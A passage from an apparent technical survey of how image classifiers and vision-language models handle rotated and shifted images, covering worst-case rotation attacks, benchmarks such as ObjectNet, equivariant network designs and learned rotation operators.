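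The usual attack method, which follows the gradient of the loss, also worked badly. When Engstrom and colleagues used it for 200 steps to find a harmful angle and shift, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy, about three times its accuracy when they tried ten random combinations of angle and shift. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attack that follows the gradient soon gets stuck at a low local maximum. A tester who relied on gradients would therefore have badly overestimated the network's stability under rotation.

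Training on rotated pictures greatly improved worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten. Training on the worst of ten random alterations of each picture worked better, giving worst-case accuracy of 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Adding a majority vote over several slightly altered copies of each picture raised these scores to as much as 82% and 56%.

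### Why a one-pixel shift can matter

Even a tiny shift can change a convolutional network's answer, although its sliding grids of weights should help it cope better with shifts than with turns. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel, without searching for a harmful shift, and counted how often the networks' answers changed. Two versions of ResNet-50 changed their answers 6% and 14% of the time when Azulay and Weiss moved an ordinary crop, and 20% and 29% of the time when they first shrank the picture and placed it on a black background.

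A network's output can change when an object shifts because most networks save computation by keeping only some of the positions after certain layers, which is called subsampling. Suppose a convolutional layer detects dogs' ears, and the network adds up its responses over the whole picture. Without subsampling, if the dog moves one pixel to the right, the response moves too and the total stays the same. But if the network keeps every second position and the detector responds at exactly one, the total is 1 when the ear is at an even position and 0 when it is at an odd one. These reductions multiply through the network. In Inception-ResNet-v2, the last layers keep only one position in 60 in each direction, so by this reasoning the output is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

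Blurring the responses before subsampling helps, but the next layer can undo the benefit. For example, blurring might turn a single response of 1 into the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value then gives either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on where the response was. The total is 8 either way, but if the next layer sets values below 5 to zero, it outputs 0 in the first case and 6 in the second. Azulay and Weiss found that networks with such blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time on small pictures with a black background.

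A network could still learn to ignore shifts, because its training pictures are cropped at random positions. Azulay and Weiss found that networks do learn this, but mainly for pictures that resemble the training set. They measured how similar each test picture was to its ten closest training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it did so up to about 30% of the time for the least typical. ImageNet's photographs are framed very uniformly. Nearly all its Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in close-up with the face in the middle. This result supports Gary Marcus's idea of a training space better than the pixel attacks do, because the networks became less stable as pictures got further from the training examples.

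Larger training sets have made these label changes rarer. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2, the encoder trained on pictures without labels, by moving the crop of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 2.4% of the pictures, compared with 5.5% for ResNet-50. When they chose the worst one-pixel shift, these rates rose to 6.6% and 13.6%.

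The encoder's internal representations were less stable than the labels. Shifman and Weiss used these representations to find the picture most similar to each image among 1,300 others of the same class. The worst one-pixel shift changed the closest match for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. This is a strict test, because several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar. Label changes are the more relevant measure for classification.

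### Turning the object in space

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to study poses that photographers seldom capture. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes against a plain grey background. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were street objects such as traffic lights. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.2% of the renderings in common upright views, slightly more than its 77.5% on ImageNet photographs, so it had no general difficulty with rendered pictures.

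In randomly chosen poses, Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Across all the poses, it gave the 30 objects 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4%, and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, misclassified 99.9%.

The 3.09% figure reflects position and distance from the camera as well as rotation, because the random poses varied all three. Inception-v3's correct answers were concentrated among poses close to the camera, where the object looked large. Alcorn and colleagues also tested these factors separately, by starting from poses that the network labelled correctly and changing one pose parameter at a time. A new random angle caused an error 69% of the time when the object turned about its vertical axis (yaw), 83% when it tipped forwards or backwards (pitch)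 and 81% when it rolled sideways. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. A new distance caused an error 81% of the time, about as often as a new angle.

Ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, were far easier for the network to classify. This suggests that many of the errors on other objects came from the new views rather than a quirk of the renderer. Alcorn and colleagues inferred that such networks have a "quite naive" understanding of a school bus. But they also called assigning every possible pose to a class an ill-posed task, and some poses surely hide what distinguishes one vehicle from another.

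### Photographs of turned objects

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* from real photographs rather than computer graphics. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), whether to photograph from above, from the side or at 45 degrees, and in which of 50 rotations to hold or place the object. An animated box on the screen showed the rotation, and workers could match it to within about 20 degrees. After checking, 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs remained. They cover 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

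ObjectNet's random instructions are controls because they largely break the links between an object and its usual room and angle. ObjectNet has no training set, and its rules forbid tuning a network on its pictures.

The accuracy of six leading ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2018 fell by 40–45% on the shared classes. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three controls, each of which lowered accuracy. Rotation therefore accounts for only part of the drop, which also includes the effect of unfamiliar examples of each object, photographed on phones in ordinary homes. Barbu and colleagues made the set easier in other ways, since most objects are in the middle of the picture and hardly anything covers them. A small share of the pictures are difficult even for people.

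Those scores are badly out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports results for a family of encoders trained on 5.4 billion examples. They classify pictures by matching them to written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. The smaller model, with about 0.1 billion weights, scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on the shared ObjectNet classes. The larger one, with 0.3 billion, scored higher on the ObjectNet classes (84.7%) than on ImageNet (83.5%).

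The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the second only the 113 shared with ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues describe those 113 as slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, which makes the second score more impressive. But ObjectNet's objects are centred and uncovered, which may offset some of the difficulty of the odd angles. Even so, the best encoders typically no longer show a large drop on ObjectNet. These results date from April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

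### Thirty-eight networks compared

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on the same pictures to find out which design choices matter. They chose 17 three-dimensional objects that ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when upright. They rendered each object in two-degree steps around three axes, mostly in poses people rarely see, against two suitable photographic backgrounds and plain grey. Poses within 10 degrees of upright served as the comparison.

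Every network did worse on the unusual poses. The average drop in accuracy was 29.5%, and the individual drops ranged from 14.5% to 45.5%. Abbas and Deny compared several influences:

- Architecture made little difference. Convolutional networks and vision transformers had similar trouble.
- The type of training made little difference either, whether a network learned from labels, from unlabelled pictures or from pictures with captions.
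- Data made the largest difference. Networks trained on about a million pictures did worst, those trained on the larger version of ImageNet did better, and most of those with 300 million or more did best. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions, was an exception, but it had no final training on ImageNet's classes.
- Size mattered when there was enough data. With the same 300 million pictures and the same method, a network with 480 million weights had the best score of all, while one with 66 million was no better than many networks trained on far fewer pictures.

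The best network was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network that learned partly from labels assigned by an earlier network. It beat the SWAG networks, which were trained on 3.6 billion pictures. Abbas and Deny say this is probably because the Noisy Student method added rotated and slanted copies of its training pictures and SWAG's did not.

Accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees. For most networks, it was only slightly lower when the object turned in space than when it turned in the plane of the picture. Training on rotated copies made the Noisy Student networks very robust to turns of the whole picture, but less robust to turns of the object alone.

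Even the best network Abbas and Deny tested mistook a tank on its end for a shield and a cannon turned 90 degrees for a harp. Other errors occurred because the picture hid a key feature, as when a hammerhead shark was seen from an angle that concealed its head. Abbas and Deny judged these errors by eye, without a formal human comparison. Ollikka, Abbas and Deny (2024) later found, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, that people excel at recognising objects in such poses.

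Abbas and Deny also combined rotation about all three axes with shrinking the object. The best network's accuracy fell to 75%. For most networks, the combined score was close to the product of the scores for each change alone. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated pictures and 90% of shrunken ones would be expected to get about 72% when both changes occur together. A few more such changes would produce a low score, even if each did little harm by itself.

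The effect was much smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 pictures from CO3D, a collection made by people walking around everyday objects with a camera, and on ImageNetV2, a newer test set of mostly conventional views. The average drop on CO3D was only 5.2%, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. CO3D may have been easier than the renderings because people walking around an object see it from every side but never upside down.

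### Searching for the worst viewpoint

None of these tests of turned objects gives a worst-case score comparable to the one from Engstrom and colleagues' grid search. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, treat the choice of viewpoint as an attack. Their method, GMVFool, searches for regions of misleading viewpoints around an object instead of a single bad angle. They used it to build ImageNet-V+, a test set of almost 100,000 pictures. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the set as ten times the size of its predecessor, ImageNet-V. The pictures come from a collection of 1,000 3D objects in 100 classes, compared with 17 objects in Abbas and Deny's experiment and 30 in Alcorn's, so a few odd 3D models have less influence on the result.

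GMVFool selected these viewpoints because they mislead a classifier. A low score on ImageNet-V+ is therefore evidence that harmful viewpoints exist and that they also mislead the network being tested, but it does not measure how often a user would encounter one.

More recent encoders still depend on viewpoint in at least one other task, segmentation, which means marking out the area of a picture that an object covers. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that segmentation accuracy typically declined as the view moved further from the reference views. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was generally the best model, but it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme angles. This does not contradict the high ObjectNet scores, because an encoder could outline an object less precisely and still name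 it correctly.

### What a failure means on each test

The tests differ in ways that affect what one can conclude from an error.

| Test | How the tester chooses the angle | Pictures | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | At random, or the worst of 775 turns and shifts | Photographs, turned flat | Turns with the object |
| Alcorn and colleagues | At random, along with position and distance | Renderings | Plain grey |
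| Barbu and colleagues | At random from 50 rotations and 3 camera angles | New photographs | A random room |
| Abbas and Deny | Every two degrees around three axes | Renderings | Two photographs and plain grey |
| Ruan and colleagues | A search for viewpoints that mislead | Views of 3D objects | Not controlled separately |

Alcorn's test samples poses at random, so an overturned school bus counts as much as an upright one, although it is far rarer on the road. The 3.09% therefore indicates how narrow the range of familiar poses was, but it does not measure the error rate of a car's camera.

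With renderings, a tester can change only the angle, so the angle must be involved if the classifier's answer changes. However, the same might not happen with photographs. ObjectNet avoids this problem by using photographs, but it changes several things at once.

The background may raise or lower a network's accuracy. Abbas and Deny compared turning the object alone with turning the whole picture. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best ones did better when it turned with the object. When Abbas and Deny turned only the background, the weaker networks lost accuracy. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than most failures on turned objects, because the object had not changed. The best networks improved when the photographic backgrounds were removed. Some of these networks' errors therefore seem to have come from the mismatch between an upright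 scene and an overturned object, not from a failure to recognise the shape.

### More pictures, more poses

The simplest explanation for the advantage of large training sets is that they contain more unusual views. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class. Suppose, for illustration, that one bus photograph in 1,000 shows the bus on its side. ImageNet would then contain about one such picture. If buses were equally common in a collection of 300 million pictures, it would contain about 300,000 pictures of buses, including about 300 of buses on their sides. The number of examples of any other rare pose would increase by the same factor if the pose were equally common in both collections.

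A network that correctly labels an overturned bus may have learned either that turning an object does not change what it is, or separately what buses look like on their sides. Both would raise its score in the same way. In the second case, a pose that was out of distribution for an ImageNet network is familiar to the newer network, so the test no longer measures generalisation to new poses.

Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet and on unusual poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular 3D models from all sides, and little of this carried over to other models from the same classes. AlexNet is an old design and 30 objects are very few, so a modern network trained on thousands of objects might learn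 something more general.

There are hints of this in the results for Noisy Student. It recognised a forklift in every orientation that Abbas and Deny tried, and photographs of upside-down forklifts must be rare even among 300 million. Perhaps it combined what it had learned about forklifts with what it had learned from turned pictures of other objects. But it had also trained on artificially rotated copies of images, possibly including forklifts, so some of those poses may not have been new. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to search the training set for similar views, or keep certain poses of a class out of training and test the network on them.

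## Can rotation invariance be built in or learned?

Engineers can make a network handle rotated images in three main ways. They can train it on rotated copies, build rotational symmetry into its layers, or have it learn how rotation changes its internal representation. All three have raised accuracy on rotated images, but they differ in how far the improvement extends beyond the rotations in the training set. Most of the success so far has been with in-plane rotation.

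### Training on rotated copies

The simplest method is to turn each training picture by a random angle and keep its label. Engstrom and colleagues got better results by training on the most harmful of ten random alterations. A related method adds a penalty to the loss whenever the network's output changes under a turn:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · max over g of d(f(x), f(g·x))

Here g is a permitted rotation, g·x is the rotated picture, d measures the difference between two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 0.9 on an upright photograph and 0.4 at its worst angle, 25 degrees. A randomly chosen angle would probably miss this drop, but the penalty targets it. The first term still rewards the right answer.

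Training on rotated copies of images helps when the copies cover the angles in the test. *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) trained small vision transformers on rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits rotated to various angles. Adding randomly rotated and shifted copies raised accuracy from 81.25% to 91.67%. But the original training digits were already rotated, so this test mainly measures how well a network learns from a limited number of rotated examples, not how well it handles new angles.

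Dinh and Deny (2026) note in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* that this method works best when the training examples are spread evenly over the full range of rotations expected in use. That is easy for two-dimensional images, but harder when the examples cover only a limited range and nobody can generate the rest.

The method would be more powerful if its effect spread from some classes to others. Suppose a network sees dogs and cats at every angle but horses only upright. If it has learned that turning an animal doesn't change what it is, it should also recognise an upside-down horse. In 2025, Andrea Perin and Stéphane Deny published a theory of how well deep networks learn symmetries from data. According to *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), Perin and Deny concluded that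 traditional architectures are ill-suited to learning such invariances and generalising them.

Perin and Deny's theory is based on kernel methods, which label a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures. This suggests why the symmetry might not spread from one class to another. Measured by pixels, an upside-down horse may be closer to the many upside-down dogs in the training set than to any upright horse. The network would then label it "dog", despite training on thousands of rotated animals. For the symmetry to carry over, the network's similarity measure would have to place horses at different angles closer together than horses and dogs at the same angle. Alcorn's AlexNet had a similar problem within classes, since it learned to recognise particular 3D models from all sides but not other models of the same kind of object.

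### One filter in four orientations

The second approach guarantees the symmetry before training begins by making the layers equivariant. For a layer f and a turn g, this means

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Engineers choose a set of rotations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a rotation in the set. Mathematicians call such a set a group. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, and a 270-degree rotation undoes a 90-degree one.

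The usual way to satisfy the equation is group convolution, which Zaheer and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper by Taco Cohen and Max Welling. A group convolution slides each small filter across the picture in every orientation in the group, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer uses each filter in only one orientation.

A two-by-two filter with weights of +1 in both upper cells and −1 in both lower cells responds strongly where the picture is bright above and dark below. Turning it clockwise in quarter turns gives three more filters, which respond to brightness on the right, below and on the left. If all four are applied to a patch with brightness 9 and 7 in the upper row and 2 and 1 in the lower row, the first response is 9 + 7 − 2 − 1 = 13. Turning the patch a quarter turn clockwise puts 2 and 9 in the upper row and 1 and 7 in the lower row.

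| Filter responds to brightness | Response to the original patch | Response after a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Above | 13 | 3 |
| On the right | −3 | 13 |
| Below | −13 | −3 |
| On the left | 3 | −13 |

The turn has moved each response down one place, and the last one to the top, without changing any values. The list of four is therefore equivariant. Its maximum, 13, is invariant, because rearranging a list does not change its largest entry. In a larger picture, the same happens at every position, and the positions turn too. The network learns only the four weights of the first filter and copies them into the other three, so it needs no turned examples to respond correctly to a turned edge.

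A network that took the maximum over orientations immediately would lose too much information. Suppose a picture contains two strokes that either form a right angle or run parallel. If the network keeps only the maximum response to each stroke, it discards the strokes' directions and cannot use the edges to distinguish the two figures. Equivariant networks therefore usually keep the orientations separate through most of their layers and combine them near the end.

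Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, treat the problem as one of choosing good invariant features. They call a set of features Φ discriminative if two patterns have the same features only when one is a turned copy of the other:

Φ(p₁) = Φ(p₂) implies p₂ = g·p₁ for some g

Karella and colleagues' network describes each part of a picture with numbers that have a length and an angle, like clock hands. When the picture turns by θ, the hand of type k turns by kθ and keeps its length. If the type 1 hand points to 20 degrees and the type 2 hand to 100 degrees, the second angle minus twice the first is 60 degrees. After the picture turns by 30 degrees, the hands point to 50 and 160 degrees, and the difference is still 60. The network can therefore keep the lengths and these angle differences, which describe the pattern but not its orientation. In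 principle this works for any angle, and Karella and colleagues report that the network matches or exceeds the accuracy of equivariant networks with less computation.

### Equivariant transformers

Vision transformers are harder to make equivariant because a standard one adds a different learned code to the patch at each position. When the image is rotated, a patch that moves from the top to the side receives a different code. REViT omits these codes. It first applies a filter in several orientations, then uses group convolutions to compute lists of numbers that determine how patches influence each other. The strength of each influence depends on the dot product of two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If rotating the image rearranges both lists in the same way, the dot product and the strength of the influence stay the same.

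The patches must also fit the chosen rotations. A square grid maps onto itself after a 90-degree rotation but not after a 60-degree one, so Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, built a version with hexagonal patches. They also proved that, with a single attention head, an equivariant attention layer can compute every symmetry-preserving function that an ordinary one can.

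The table gives the results of Zaheer and colleagues on rotated MNIST, with Cohen and Welling's convolutional networks as the baseline.

| Network | Built-in turns | Accuracy | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 94.7% | 21,800 |
| Convolutional | Four | 98.21% | 77,800 |
| Convolutional | Eight | 98.5% | 77,800 |
| REViT | None | 95.97% | 44,300 |
| REViT | Four | 98.73% | 97,700 |
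| REViT | Eight | 98.92% | 101,400 |

The networks with built-in turns are also larger, which may explain part of their advantage. A fairer comparison uses smaller versions of REViT with about 44,000 weights each. They scored 95.97% with no built-in turns, 97.48% with four and 98.03% with eight, so eight turns roughly halved the errors. More turns do not always help, as accuracy was 99.01% with twelve and 98.89% with sixteen. The amount of arithmetic also grows in proportion to the number of turns.

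Built-in symmetry also helped on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, REViT scored 89.2% without it and 92.68% with quarter turns and mirror images built in. Most photographs are upright, but the edges and textures in them point in all directions, so a network with built-in symmetry can learn each pattern once instead of separately at several orientations.

Equivariant transformers have only recently become practical on ImageNet. The number of comparisons in ordinary attention grows with the square of the number of positions. *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) describes a design that compares positions only within seven-by-seven windows, which reduces the comparisons for a 56-by-56 grid from 9.8 million to about 154,000. A quarter turn still maps each window onto a whole window, so the design preserves equivariance to quarter turns.

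| Network | Built-in symmetry | ImageNet accuracy | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer, trained on turned and mirrored copies | None | 72.08% | 22 million |
| Equivariant ResNet | Quarter turns and mirror images | 77.37% | 11 million |
| REViT | Quarter turns and mirror images | 79.27% | 18 million |
| REViT-v2, largest version | Quarter turns and mirror images | 80.9% | 47 million |

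These results show that a network with built-in rotation symmetry can learn from a million photographs, but not how much the symmetry contributed. REViT differs from the ordinary transformer in other ways, using convolutions and gradually reducing resolution, and it wasn't compared with an otherwise identical network without the symmetry. The accuracies are for the standard images, and neither paper reports how its ImageNet networks perform on rotated ones.

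### Between the built-in angles

Rotating a square picture by 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, but rotating it by 45 degrees does not. To fill the pixel one step to the right of the centre, the software looks up a point 0.71 steps across and 0.71 steps up or down in the original picture. No pixel lies there, so the software usually mixes the four nearest ones, with 50% from the diagonal neighbour, about 21% from each of the two adjacent pixels and about 9% from the centre. The rotated picture therefore contains slightly different information, and the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) holds only approximately.

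Zaheer and colleagues measured how often a network gave an image the same label before and after rotation. On rotated MNIST, the version of REViT with four built-in rotations always kept the same label at those rotations, and the version with eight kept it 99.37% of the time. An ordinary vision transformer kept the same label 84.34% of the time at the four rotations and 80.13% at the eight. Reducing the resolution early in the network also caused small errors. On breast tissue images, a version that did this kept the same label 99.45% of the time at quarter turns, even though these fit the pixel grid exactly. The cause may be related to the subsampling that makes convolutional networks sensitive to shifts.

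Angles that are not built into a network are a better test of generalisation, because the design does not guarantee the result. Zaheer and colleagues rotated pictures by random angles and mirrored half of them. The version with four built-in rotations kept its label 97.19% of the time and the version with eight 96.11%, compared with 85.38% for the ordinary transformer. The stability therefore extends well beyond the built-in angles, though four rotations did slightly better than eight. The gap would probably have been smaller if the ordinary transformers had been trained on artificially rotated copies. The measure also counts a wrong label as consistent if it stays wrong.

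Built-in symmetry can also remove information the task requires, such as the difference between a 6 and a 9. Similarly, one test set in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains two block shapes that are mirror images of each other, and a network invariant to reflection cannot distinguish them. A designer therefore has to know in advance which changes do not affect the label.

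### Learning what a turn does

Dinh and Deny object to built-in symmetry because the designer must specify the transformation mathematically. They propose that the network instead learn an operator, a fixed rule that changes its internal representation to match a small rotation of the image. If the rule is right, applying it repeatedly should represent larger rotations, including ones that never occurred in training.

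They tested this on blue digits against a random black-and-white checkerboard, leaving out the 9 because of its resemblance to a turned 6. The digits could appear at ten angles, 36 degrees apart, but training used only the five from −72 to 72 degrees. Training worked as follows:

1. The program turned the same digit by two different numbers of steps, k₁ and k₂.
2. An encoder changed each picture into a list of 70 numbers.
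3. The program applied the operator φ in reverse, k₁ times to the first list and k₂ times to the second, to undo the turns.
4. The loss rewarded the network for making the two resulting lists match and for labelling the digit correctly.

In one version, Dinh and Deny supplied the operator, which moved the numbers along by one place, much as a quarter turn moved the four filter responses in the earlier example. In the other version, the network learned the operator from a random start. Its only guidance was a penalty if 70 repetitions of the operator failed to return every list to its original state. Any turn that comes full circle after ten steps avoids this penalty.

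The network was not given a digit's rotation angle at test time. It tried undoing each of the ten possible rotations, compared the results with 2,000 stored examples in known positions, and used the closest match.

| Network | Five angles used in training | Five new angles |
|---|---|---|
| Same design without an operator | 74.5–79.0% | 25.2–31.7% |
| Learned operator, angle unknown | 85.4–89.3% | 85.6–87.4% |
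| Learned operator, angle given | 96.0–96.3% | 95.3–96.1% |

The middle row is good evidence that the network generalises to new angles. It was not trained on digits turned by 180 degrees, yet it labelled them about as well as upright ones, because a half turn is five repetitions of a step it had already learned. The gap of about nine points between the last two rows arises because the network sometimes chooses the wrong angle.

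Shifts gave more mixed results. When the shift was unknown, accuracy with the learned operator stayed above 91% for vertical shifts but fell to 71.7% for the largest horizontal shift. The network without an operator scored 28.3% on that horizontal shift. Dinh and Deny also trained networks on horizontal and vertical shifts separately and tested them on both together. Accuracy remained high for most combinations. With 14 positions in each direction, there are 196 combinations, so learning the directions separately takes far fewer examples than training on every combination.

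The network still had a lot of help. During training, it received the number of steps each picture had been turned, and at test time it had a list of possible turns to try. It learned how a turn changes a picture, but people had already chosen rotation as the transformation to learn.

Nobody has yet shown that this method can handle new transformations in large, complex datasets. Dinh and Deny give several reasons why that may be difficult. There is no theory of how reliable an operator will be outside its training range. An encoder with a single layer of weighted sums is enough for rotating or shifting a flat picture, but more complicated changes may need many layers. It is also unclear where in the network the operator should go and what mathematical form it should have.

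### Transformers and three-dimensional points

Santos-Escriche and colleagues report that an ordinary transformer can sometimes extend a symmetry beyond the range it was trained on, without any special operator. They trained small transformers on objects such as furniture, each represented by 1,024 points in three dimensions. The training objects were rotated by less than 90 degrees, and those in the harder test by 90 to 180 degrees. The transformer was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, a network with special parts that bring an object into a standard position. Changes of size were the easiest to extend to a new range, and changes of position were the hardest.

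The way attention works is part of the explanation. A transformer compares points through dot products of their coordinates, weighted by learned numbers, and turning both points leaves an unweighted dot product unchanged. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. After a quarter turn the points become (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and their dot product is still 3. The trained networks used this property, and the pattern of influences between an object's points hardly changed when the object turned.

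This result is compatible with Perin and Deny's pessimism about ordinary networks, despite the apparent conflict. In these experiments, the training data included rotated examples of every class, so the network did not have to generalise the symmetry from some classes to others. Its operations also suited rotation from the start, so the result reflects both learning and design. The network still had to learn suitable weights, and DeepSets, another network for sets of points, did much worse with the same training.

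The transformers needed more examples to learn to ignore both rotation and changes of position than to learn to ignore either alone, and the result was less reliable. This matters for photographs, in which an object's angle, position and size usually vary together. Santos-Escriche and colleagues limit their claims to sets of points and leave images to future work. An image gives a network brightness values on a grid instead of coordinates, so the dot products do not have the same property.

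### The hidden side

Rotating a flat picture is an operation on pictures, since the old picture determines the new one apart from the corners and some blending. A photograph of an object doesn't always determine how the object will look after it turns in space. For example, a mug with its handle hidden behind it can look identical in a photograph to a cup that has no handle but is otherwise the same. After a half turn, the mug's handle is visible and the two photographs differ. No rule g can take the first photograph to the correct second one in both cases, so engineers cannot write down the condition f(g·x) = g·f(x) for out-of-plane rotation of a photographed object.

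Group convolution works only for turns about the line of sight, because other turns bring parts of the object's far side into view. Santos-Escriche and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the network three-dimensional coordinates, which include the far side. A network given only one photograph has to infer the far side from similar objects in its training data.

The model of Khazoum and colleagues does this for a narrow family of objects. They wanted to explain mental rotation, the ability to judge whether two pictures show the same object from different sides. Their objects consist of ten cubes joined in a chain with three bends, and the alternative to "same" is "mirror image". The model has three parts:

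- An encoder changes one picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers. It learned from 50,000 pairs of pictures of the same object in different poses. For each pair, the program turned one picture's grid to match the other pose and rewarded the encoder if the grid then produced the other picture.
- A second network describes the grid as nine steps from cube to cube, such as up, left or back.
- A third network compares two such descriptions. It either gives an answer or orders a turn of 90 or 180 degrees, which the program applies to the grid before trying again.

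Khazoum and colleagues' model answered the same-or-mirror task correctly for 96.13% of pairs of objects it had never seen. They also trained ordinary networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, directly on this task. These were almost perfect on the training objects but did no better than guessing on new ones, except when the objects turned only in the plane of the picture. The task was otherwise the same, so this exception is direct evidence that out-of-plane rotation is harder for ordinary networks.

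Turning the grid proved unnecessary, as a version that compared the two descriptions without any turns scored 97.03%. However, the second network could not describe the objects reliably when Khazoum and colleagues removed the encoder and gave it the pictures directly. The success therefore seems to depend on the three-dimensional representation and how the model learned it.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to everyday objects. Every test object was a chain of ten cubes, seen from the same height and turned about a vertical axis. With so few possibilities, the visible part often reveals much about the hidden part, which is less true of a backpack or an animal. The second network also learned from correct descriptions of the objects, which photographs lack.

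### Has an invariant network passed the test?

If engineers build a network so that a quarter turn of the image cannot change its answer, its stability on that test is not evidence of what it has learned. Zaheer and colleagues showed this by measuring the equivariance of their ImageNet design with random weights. The untrained network could not recognise anything, yet its internal responses rotated with the image almost perfectly.

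Networks with built-in invariance can also still rely on shortcuts. An equivariant network that identifies cows by the grass around them still labels the picture "cow" at every angle, because the grass rotates with the picture. A rotation test would reveal a problem in an ordinary network that used this shortcut, but the equivariant network passes it.

There is also a good case for counting built-in invariance as visual generalisation, since the definition does not restrict where the ability comes from. Convolutional networks have some built-in tolerance to shifts, and few people would call that cheating. A rotation-invariant design also guarantees only that the network gives the same answer when an image is rotated, so the network must still learn the right answer. Reaching 98.92% on rotated MNIST required learning, and the gain on upright CIFAR-10 photographs suggests that the symmetry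 helped the network learn useful patterns.

Khazoum and colleagues favour building in suitable structure rather than hoping it will emerge from larger networks and more data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues report the opposite trend in science. AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, replaced the strict built-in symmetry of AlphaFold2 with training on rotated examples, and several later systems did the same. With enough data, this simpler method has given similar results using less computation. That supports it as an engineering choice, but a network trained on every angle has not shown that it can generalise to new ones either.

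Both sides are right about different questions. Built-in invariance is a full success if the goal is a microscope program that gives the same diagnosis when a slide is the other way round. But it is little evidence that training produced more than a fit to familiar pictures, which is better tested with changes that neither the design nor the training covered. For that second question, Dinh and Deny's results at new angles are more informative than perfect stability at four built-in ones, even though their pictures are much simpler.

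Rotating only the object would be a useful test for networks like REViT. Their guarantee holds only when the whole picture turns, not when a bus lies on its side while the road and sky stay upright. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained on rotated copies performed less well when the object turned alone. If an equivariant network kept its accuracy in this test, the symmetry of its layers could not fully explain why.

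## Can vision-language models cope with rotation?

Vision-language models answer questions in words, so researchers can ask them much more about a rotated picture than what it shows. Claims that these models fail at rotation often run four tasks together. Suppose a model sees a photograph of a mug and then another in which the mug has turned:

- Naming means identifying the turned object.
- Matching means deciding whether the second picture could be the first one after a turn.
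- Measuring means working out how far the mug turned, or in which direction.
- Predicting means working out what the mug would look like after a further turn.

In studies from 2025 and 2026, vision-language models named familiar objects almost perfectly, though the test was easy. The best models matched rotated photographs well but had more trouble with rotated letters. Most models performed close to chance when they had to measure or predict an object's rotation.

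### Naming a turned object

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested object naming as part of SERGE, a benchmark of image pairs. They showed six models a picture together with a copy rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and asked them to choose the main object from a list of seven that included dog, guitar and house. All six models named the object correctly for every photograph, and even on sketches the lowest score was 94.5%.

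These scores are weak evidence of how well the models recognise turned objects, because the models also saw the upright picture and could have named the object from that. Showing only the turned picture is a better test. Ollikka, Abbas and Deny did this with vision-language models in a comparison with people, described in the next section. Some recent vision encoders score up to 84.7% on ObjectNet, which suggests that they cope well with single photographs of turned objects.

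### Matching an image with its rotated copy

SERGE's main question is, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The right answer is yes for half of the pairs, where the second image is a rotated copy of the first, and no for the rest, where it is a rotated copy of a different image.

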